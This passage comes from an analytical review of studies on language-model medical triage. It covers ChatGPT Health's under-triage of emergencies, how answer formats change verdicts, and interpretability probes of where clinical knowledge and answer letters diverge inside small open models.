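The last row is the hardest to classify. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition, even when mild. A doctor who follows that rule and sees only the explanation would choose D, which would make the output a contradiction. A patient who doesn't know the rule would read "early or mild" and "not in obvious severe distress" and probably choose C. The explanation contains no recommendation for emergency care. Both the explanation and the letter support seeing a doctor, but the diagnosis warrants a faster visit, so "difference of degree" fits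 best. The explanation isn't one-sided either, because it includes facts that favor waiting.

C and D both tell the patient to see a doctor, so most mismatches between them will be differences of degree, but the delay can still be dangerous. An explanation that told the patient to go to the emergency room now would flatly contradict a C, and none of the ten excerpts does this. They are only excerpts, though, and the one that gives ketoacidosis as the likely diagnosis has words missing in the middle, which could change its meaning.

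There is some evidence that the reassuring facts in the diabetes explanations influenced the letter. The explanations cite normal potassium, normal kidney function and stable vital signs. When the researchers left out all test results and vital signs, ChatGPT Health chose D in all 16 responses. The researchers suggest that the model may give too much weight to normal values in an emergency. But this version also left out the abnormal glucose and ketone results. For asthma, leaving out the data made failures slightly more common. Removing only the normal values would be a better test.

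Other chatbots have also recognized a danger in psychiatric emergencies and then given a reason why it could wait, as in the asthma explanations. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked each chatbot for a letter from A to D and a rationale. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency cases (5.5%), choosing C (assessment within 24–48 hours) each time. In their rationales, they often recognized that the patient had severely deteriorated, but justified C by pointing out that a classic sign of an emergency was absent, such as active suicidal intent or current violence.

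### The missing mismatch rate

Neither the supplement nor the peer review file for the ChatGPT Health study reports how often the explanations didn't match the letters. The figure of 33 in 64 doesn't measure this, because it compares the letters with the physicians' decisions, not with the explanations.

Counting recognized dangers and triage errors separately would not give a mismatch rate either. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports both for 50 high-risk respiratory cases:

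| Model | Cases with every warning sign recognized | Cases under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 44 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 34 | 11 |

ChatGPT-5.5 missed at least one warning sign in six of the 50 cases and under-triaged four. If all four under-triaged cases are among those six, the model never recognized every sign and then recommended care that was too slow. But all four could instead be among the 44 cases in which it missed no signs. The totals for the other two models leave the same uncertainty.

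For ChatGPT Health, researchers could settle the question by hiding the letters and asking readers to infer them from the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal that they would make every response public. The readers should include doctors and people without medical training, since the ketoacidosis example shows that the two groups may infer different letters from the same text. Doctors' answers would test whether the advice fits the medical facts in the explanation, and lay readers' answers whether the explanation contains any hint that the letter is wrong.

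The confidence percentages are little help in telling whether a letter is correct. They averaged 79% for correct letters and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences in vignette difficulty.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), a spokesperson said the study tested immediate decisions, whereas follow-up questions in real conversations can change the assessment of risk. The spokesperson also said ChatGPT Health was still available only to a limited number of users. Pulse reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research and that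 it continuously updates the model.

The objection has some force because the prompt told the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. One of the journal's reviewers had raised a similar concern and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test any other wording, but they added the forced choice to the study's limitations.

They also argued that ChatGPT Health would probably do no better with real patients, who give less complete information than the vignettes did. That is plausible but untested, and so is OpenAI's suggestion that conversation would help. In a separate study that Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, describes, people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots and then decided what to do. Only 43% made the right decision about next steps. (OpenAI responded that this study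 used an older version of ChatGPT.)

OpenAI's reply is more convincing for asthma than for ketoacidosis. In the asthma case, asking how the patient's breathing was changing might have led the model to choose D. But if ketoacidosis is always an emergency, a model that has already identified it as the most likely diagnosis doesn't need to ask the patient anything else before recommending emergency care.

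### A letter or free text

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested whether the required letter could itself cause under-triage. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, so they tested five other models. They gave each model one asthma case, which language models had written under a physician's direction, and asked for either a letter or an answer in free text. They repeated this 25 times per format. A third condition restored all the instructions from the original study. These are the numbers of responses that recommended emergency care:

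| Model | Letter required | Free text | All original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the models, changing the format made the difference between 0 and 25 out of 25, which chance can't explain. But these are repeated answers to one description of one patient, so they don't show how the models handle asthma in general.

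The same paper shows that the models' choices depend heavily on the case, and that forced choice does not push every model toward waiting. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two of the models the original study's asthma prompt without test results, in all 16 variants and with a letter required. GPT-5.2, which had chosen the emergency letter in only 4 of 25 responses to the other case, now chose it in all 16. Claude Opus 4.6, which had chosen it every time before, now did so in only 7 of 16.

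In a broader comparison across 17 scenarios, the models were correct 70.1% of the time with messages in a patient's own style and free-text answers, and 63.6% of the time with the exam-style format. The first version of the paper concluded that the exam-style format made good advice look like under-triage.

### The original vignettes in other formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues later ran a fuller replication with all 60 original vignettes and six models. They rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, trying to keep every fact, and a physician checked the rewrites. This time, free-text answers to these messages were correct slightly less often than answers to the original structured prompts (78.7% versus 81.8%).

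The researchers also tested the other two combinations of wording and answer format:

| Wording of the case | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Accuracy fell clearly only when the model was given the patient's message and answered in free text. It was highest when the model was given the patient's message and had to answer with a letter. With the original wording, answering in free text made little difference.

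The differences were larger for the four clear emergencies. The table gives the number of responses scored as D. Two LLM judges converted each free-text answer to a letter, and where they disagreed, the table shows both counts:

| Emergency | Original prompt, letter | Patient's message, free text | Patient's message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
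| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The 50% under-triage rate in free text is close to the original study's 52%, but it overstates how worrying the answers were. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. The judges often scored this advice as C because they had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

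No letter fits "get seen today" well. C allows the patient to wait until tomorrow or the day after, and D means going to the emergency room immediately. A model that has to pick a letter may choose D, while a judge reading the same kind of advice may classify it as C.

Free-text answers often contain several recommendations. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 advises sitting down and sipping water, lists symptoms that would require an emergency call, and only at the end asks questions, which Hua and colleagues consider the right next step. An auditor looking for a contradiction would first have to decide which recommendation was the verdict. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, about 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the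 patient a direct question.

A conditional warning can still be a mistake. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who mentioned occasional chest tightness. The model told the patient to seek emergency care if new or severe chest pain occurred, but a clinician judged that the chest tightness already called for urgent instructions. The model had listed a relevant danger sign but treated it as something that might happen later. This error is closer to the asthma explanations than to a contradiction, because the advice follows from the model's reading of the symptoms.

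Some of the measured under-triage may also come from disagreement among doctors. The three physicians in the original study used published guidelines to decide that the asthma cases required D, but the physician who checked Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results disagreed. If C is defensible for a patient who can still speak in full sentences, many of ChatGPT Health's asthma explanations and letters were reasonable as well as consistent with each other.

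### Why both replication results stand

Three models always recommended emergency care for an asthma case in free text but seldom chose the letter for emergency care. Across the 60 original vignettes, free-text answers were slightly less accurate. These results are compatible because the first comes from a single case with a large format effect, while the second is an average over many cases, most of which were not emergencies.

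The researchers also changed different things in each comparison. In the 17-scenario study, the patient-style messages often left out measurements, and the researchers removed the system prompt and the letter requirement together. In the fuller replication, they tried to keep the facts the same and tested the wording and answer format separately. They now say their earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage does not hold in general.

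The answer format can change a model's verdict. The model reads the instruction to choose a letter before it writes anything, so a prompt with that instruction is a different input from one without it and can produce a different decision. Similarly, Jin and Chen found that asking GPT-4o to explain its code reviews made it reject more correct code. A study of models' internal features, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite, suggests that the format affects how a model produces its answer rather than how it reads the case.

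Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of its 25 letter answers. Because these were 50 separate outputs, the difference does not show that the model knew the right answer and then chose a letter that contradicted it. When the model had to choose a letter, it may have judged the case less urgent, and any explanation it gave could have supported that letter.

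The gap between a model's free-text and letter answers does not measure how often the model contradicts itself. Suppose a model answers a case 25 times in each format. Every free-text answer says to go to the emergency room, while every letter answer says the patient shows no sign of respiratory failure and chooses C, a less urgent option. The formats disagree completely, but no answer contradicts itself. Now suppose another model recommends emergency care in both formats, but each of its letter answers explains why the patient can safely wait and then chooses D, the emergency option. The formats agree completely, but all 25 letter answers contradict themselves.

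Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the current version of their paper. Because they collected separate responses, the difference between formats could reflect a change in the model's advice, a change caused by scoring it, or both. They have narrowed the paper's title and conclusions accordingly.

A test for contradiction would keep the model's free-text answer in the conversation and then ask the model to choose a letter. If the model had written "go to the emergency room now" and then chose C, it would contradict advice still in the conversation. If it had written "get seen today", neither C nor D would clearly contradict that, so the test would also need a letter for same-day care.

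## Where clinical facts and the answer letter separate inside a model

The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the answer format can change a model's triage advice. It compared only outputs, so it couldn't show where inside a model the change happens. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in three small open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

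The researchers considered two hypotheses. According to the representation-shift hypothesis, asking for a letter changes how the model represents the patient's case, so an asthma attack might register as milder. According to the output-mapping hypothesis, the model represents the case in much the same way whatever the format, but the format changes how it turns that representation into an answer. If output mapping is right, it could help explain why a model sometimes gives the wrong label alongside a rationale with the right conclusion.

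### Letters and free text in three small models

The study used the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. In the main comparison, a model received a patient's message either alone or followed by 50 to 60 tokens that listed options A to D and asked for a single letter. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers to letters. These are the percentages of correct answers, along with those for the vignettes' original, more structured wording:

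| Model | Patient's message, letter | Patient's message, free text | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 71.7 | 58.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 70.0 |

With the patient's messages, forced choice lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 17 points and raised Gemma 3 12B's by 10. The other differences between letter and free-text answers could be due to chance.

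Some of these scores are worse than they look, because C was an acceptable answer to 38 of the 60 vignettes. A model that always chose C would score 63%, more than Gemma 3 4B's 55%.

Most answers that changed between formats moved by one level of urgency. In 14 cases, Gemma 3 4B chose the wrong letter but answered correctly in free text. In 13 of those, it chose B (a doctor's visit in the coming weeks) but recommended C (24–48 hours) in free text. Gemma 3 12B did better with a letter than in free text in six cases. One was the symptoms-only version of the diabetic ketoacidosis case, where the model chose D (the emergency room) but the judges read its free-text answer as C.

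### What the patient's message activates

As a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In Gemma 3 4B, each hidden state has 2,560 numbers. To make these easier to interpret, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a hidden state by adding together a few items from a large dictionary of "features". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. For a hidden state $x$, they compute

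$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation gives each feature an activation, and the function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The second equation multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original hidden state. In the Gemma 3 4B layer that the triage study mainly used, 57 of the 16,384 features were active on a typical token. The approximation was off by about 14% for Gemma 3 4B and 34% for Qwen3-8B.

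Fraile Navarro and colleagues selected three features per model that were active on medical text and rarely on other text, such as questions about puppies or sourdough. One of Gemma 3 4B's features was most active on the word "blood" in a sentence about a white blood cell count. The medical features almost always peaked inside the patient's message, whether or not the prompt asked for an answer letter.

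But three features can miss a lot. All three of Gemma 3 4B's features were active on the asthma case with test results, but none was active on the symptoms-only version, the vignette that ChatGPT Health under-triaged most often. The features also distinguish medical from non-medical text, which is different from distinguishing an emergency from a minor complaint.

The researchers therefore tested urgency separately, with a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Cox and colleagues used to predict a model's answer before it had reasoned. The probe had to predict whether the accepted answers to a vignette included the emergency room, which was true of 28 of the 60. It used the feature activations from either the patient's message or the last token of the prompt, and the researchers always tested it on a vignette they had left out of its training. The table gives its ROC-AUC, the chance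 that it ranks a random emergency case above a random non-emergency one:

| Model | Message, letter | Message, free text | Last token, letter | Last token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The probe identified emergencies from the message almost perfectly in both formats. This agreement is weak evidence against a representation shift because it was practically guaranteed. These models process text from left to right, and the request for a letter came after the message, so it couldn't affect the message's hidden states. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this. When they compared only the message's tokens, random features were as stable across formats as medical ones.

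The high scores show that the hidden states contain information about urgency. To test whether the format changes that information, researchers could put the request for a letter before the message and run the urgency probe again. Fraile Navarro and colleagues moved the request in one experiment, but they were testing whether Gemma 3 4B's hidden states could predict which answers would switch between right and wrong when the format changed. With the request in its usual place, the predictions for a switch from letters to free text had a ROC-AUC of up to 0.78. Moving it to the front made these predictions slightly better and another set worse.

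The results also come mainly from one late layer per model. At layer 24 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B, the medical features changed *more* between formats than random features did, apparently because they also responded to medical words in the answer options.

### At the token before the letter

A model computes its letter from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. When the prompt asked for a letter, the three medical features were inactive at this token in all 60 cases and all three models. As the table shows, urgency was also harder to decode there, although the drop was not statistically significant for Gemma 3 4B.

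However, the drop was about as large in free text, so it can't by itself explain why the two formats led to different answers. Some of the drop may also come from how the researchers measured it, because the message probe used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the message, while the last-token probe used only one position.

The last-token probe can miss information that the model uses, as it did with Qwen3-8B. The probe performed at chance, but the model's answer letters still partly reflected urgency. The model chose A for five of the eight patients who needed only home monitoring, and gave an acceptable letter for 21 of the 28 emergency cases. The information may have reached the letter in layers after the one the researchers examined, or it may have been in the 34% of the hidden state that the sparse autoencoder did not capture.

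The researchers also used a natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 12B (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model describes a hidden state in words, another tries to reconstruct the state from that description, and training makes the reconstructions more accurate. All 60 descriptions of hidden states at the end of the patient's message were mainly about medicine. At the last token before the answer letter, all 60 were mainly about the answer format, with medicine secondary. One began "Structured quiz format with answer choices".

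So the medical content was less prominent at the last token but still present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that such descriptions can invent details, but they usually get the general theme right, and this comparison relies only on the theme. A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't describe the last token of the free-text prompt, whose hidden state might also have been mostly about the form of the coming answer.

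### Direct contributions to the letter

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then estimated how much each active feature at the last token raised or lowered the score of each letter. For feature $f$ and letter $\ell$, the contribution is

$$\text{contrib}(f,\ell) = a_f\, W_{\text{dec}}[:,f]^{\top}\, W_U[:,t_\ell].$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $W_{\text{dec}}[:,f]$ is its direction, and $W_U[:,t_\ell]$ is the direction in the hidden state that raises the model's score for letter $\ell$. An active feature raises the letter's score if the two directions are similar and lowers it if they are opposed, while an inactive feature contributes nothing. For example, if a feature has an activation of 200 and the dot product of its direction with C's is 0.01, it adds 2 to the score for C.

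The researchers sorted the active features by whether they peaked in the patient's message or in the answer instructions, then added up the sizes of their contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs. Features that peaked in the instructions accounted for 93.2% of the total in Gemma 3 4B and 91.9% in Gemma 3 12B. The medical features contributed nothing because they were inactive. (The paper gives no such figures for Qwen3-8B.)

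These percentages exaggerate how much the instructions determined which letter the model chose. A feature that adds 5 to the score of every letter adds 20 to the total but doesn't favor any of them. The share of the gap between the chosen letter and the runner-up is more useful. In Gemma 3 12B, features that peaked in the message supplied 22.6% of that gap, much more than their 8.1% of the total. In Gemma 3 4B, they supplied −15%, so on average they slightly favored the runner-up, but the confidence interval includes zero.

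A feature that is most active on the instructions can also represent a clinical judgment. The instructions contain the options, such as going to the emergency room now, and the model has to compare the patient's message with them. Features that respond to the options may well represent the result of that comparison.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar separation between the chosen option and its letter in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Right after the last option, a probe could identify which option the model would choose, but the letter became easy to decode only near the answer. To distinguish the two, they reassigned the letters without moving the options or retraining the probes. The early probe still identified the chosen option's position but not its new letter.

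This suggests that choosing an option and finding its letter are separate steps even when the model answers correctly. If triage works the same way, the medical features may be inactive at the last token because the model has already used them, and their inactivity there would not be a sign of an error.

The formula can't detect such earlier use, because it measures only the direct path from one layer to the letter. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes attention heads that read the content of an option and carry the option's identity to the final token. A medical feature could influence the letter this way and still have a direct contribution of zero. The formula also leaves out the later layers and the part of the hidden state that the sparse autoencoder doesn't capture.

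Changing the hidden states is a better test of what affects the letter. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats. In a separate experiment, they subtracted the average difference at several strengths. At most two of the 60 letters changed, and both new letters were also acceptable answers. However, removing the features was a weak test because it changed the hidden state by only about 0.4% on average. The study therefore found internal differences that accompany the format effect but did not show that they cause it.

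### Shuffling the letters

A behavioral test gives stronger evidence for output mapping, at least in Gemma 3 4B. For each patient's message, the researchers reassigned the letters A to D to the four options in all 23 other possible orders, so that "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" might be A, B or D instead of C. This produced 1,380 answers per model. A model biased toward one letter would keep choosing it whatever advice it stood for, while a model that chose based only on the advice would pick the same option under any letter.

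| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original letters | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Correct with reassigned letters | 69.8% | 76.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct in free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Same letter as originally | 22.4% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| Same advice as originally | 64.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |

None of the models simply preferred one letter. A model that always gave the same advice would repeat its original letter in five of the 23 arrangements, or 22% of the time, and all three models had rates close to that.

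Gemma 3 4B did almost as well with reassigned letters as in free text, so most of its loss seems to come from the original pairing of letters and options, and little from having to choose a letter. The patient's message and the available advice were the same in every arrangement, so the model is unlikely to have misread the patient.

This explanation doesn't work for the other two models. After the letters were shuffled, Gemma 3 12B still did 4.6 points better than in free text, and Qwen3-8B did 7.1 points better. The judges' conversion of free text to letters may explain part of these differences.

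The shuffle also exposed a failure that has little to do with format. Gemma 3 4B recommended the emergency room in only two of its 1,380 answers. The emergency room was the only accepted answer for four of the 60 vignettes, and the model got all four wrong, both with the original letters and in free text. Yet the probe separated emergency cases from the rest almost perfectly using the model's hidden states for the message.

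### A gap in free-text answers

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, measured a similar gap in Qwen 2.5 7B, an older model. They gave it 400 messages and notes about patients, 144 of which described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. The model answered in free text, and a program searched its answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day". By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). A linear probe on its hidden states distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues call the 53-point difference between these two figures a gap between knowledge and action.

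That figure is the difference between two kinds of score. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while the detection rate also depends on how readily the model flags a case. A fairer comparison is accuracy, which was about 96% for the probe and 70% for the model, a difference of 26 points.

The program that searched the answers also missed some warnings. For example, it recognized "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better version, the detection rate rose to 72.9% and the original gap shrank from 53 points to 25.

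The way the researchers assembled the data may have inflated the probe's performance. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A classifier that used only the source, calling every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless, would be right 80% of the time. The probe did much better, so it must have used other information too. But it reached an AUROC of 0.96 even at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of its success may come from the wording of the messages.

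Medical images provide a clear example of this problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used probes to look for signs of a collapsed lung in models that read chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. When the researchers counted only collapsed lungs without a drain, one probe's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.598. On a cleaner set of images, probes still found some sign of the condition in models that answered "no", but the signal was weaker than in models that answered correctly and faded toward the output. (*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports another gap of this kind, between models' hidden states and the grades they give to medical evidence.)

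#### Attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using internal information to correct missed hazards. One involved Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through 33,732 medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down. The other three changed the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B. Here are the results for each method, with a random control for Steerling-8B:

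| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: turn off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: turn off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise sparse autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 22 toward detected hazards, highest strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 23 toward detected hazards, highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

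In Steerling-8B, changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. In Qwen, raising the hazard features had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The same result would appear if the change had never reached the hidden state, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues checked for this in their own experiment.

The two pushes used the average difference between the hidden states for hazards that Qwen had detected and those it had missed. At a lower strength, each gained as many hazards as it lost. The strongest push at layer 23 had a net gain of 15 but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before comparing it with a random push of the same strength. At half that strength, a random push did more harm than good, so the direction probably mattered.

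Even this modest result may be too favorable, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on. The comparison also doesn't count new false alarms among the 256 harmless messages, and a push that makes a model more likely to warn about hazards could easily cause some.

Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. This avoids changing the model's answer, but the probe would first have to distinguish hazards from harmless messages that come from the same source.

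### When a model writes its reasons first

In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiments with answer letters, the models gave no rationale, so their outputs couldn't contradict themselves. If the models had explained each case first, a mistake in choosing the letter could have made the answer contradict the explanation.

A rationale could also prevent that mistake. If the model wrote in it that the patient needed emergency care, the urgency might be much easier to decode at the last token, and the correct letter might be more likely.

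*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found some support for both possibilities in a model navigating a simple grid. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, then moved that way anyway. But replacing part of its written reasoning, or inserting a single suggested move, strongly changed which move it preferred. Targeted edits to its hidden states had no reliable effect.

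The four vignettes that Gemma 3 4B always got wrong would be good cases for testing this in triage. Researchers could ask the model to explain how urgent each case is and then choose a letter. If it recommended the emergency room in its explanations but not in its letters, the fault would lie in the step from rationale to verdict. If it recommended waiting in both, it would already have failed to use the information about urgency before choosing a letter.
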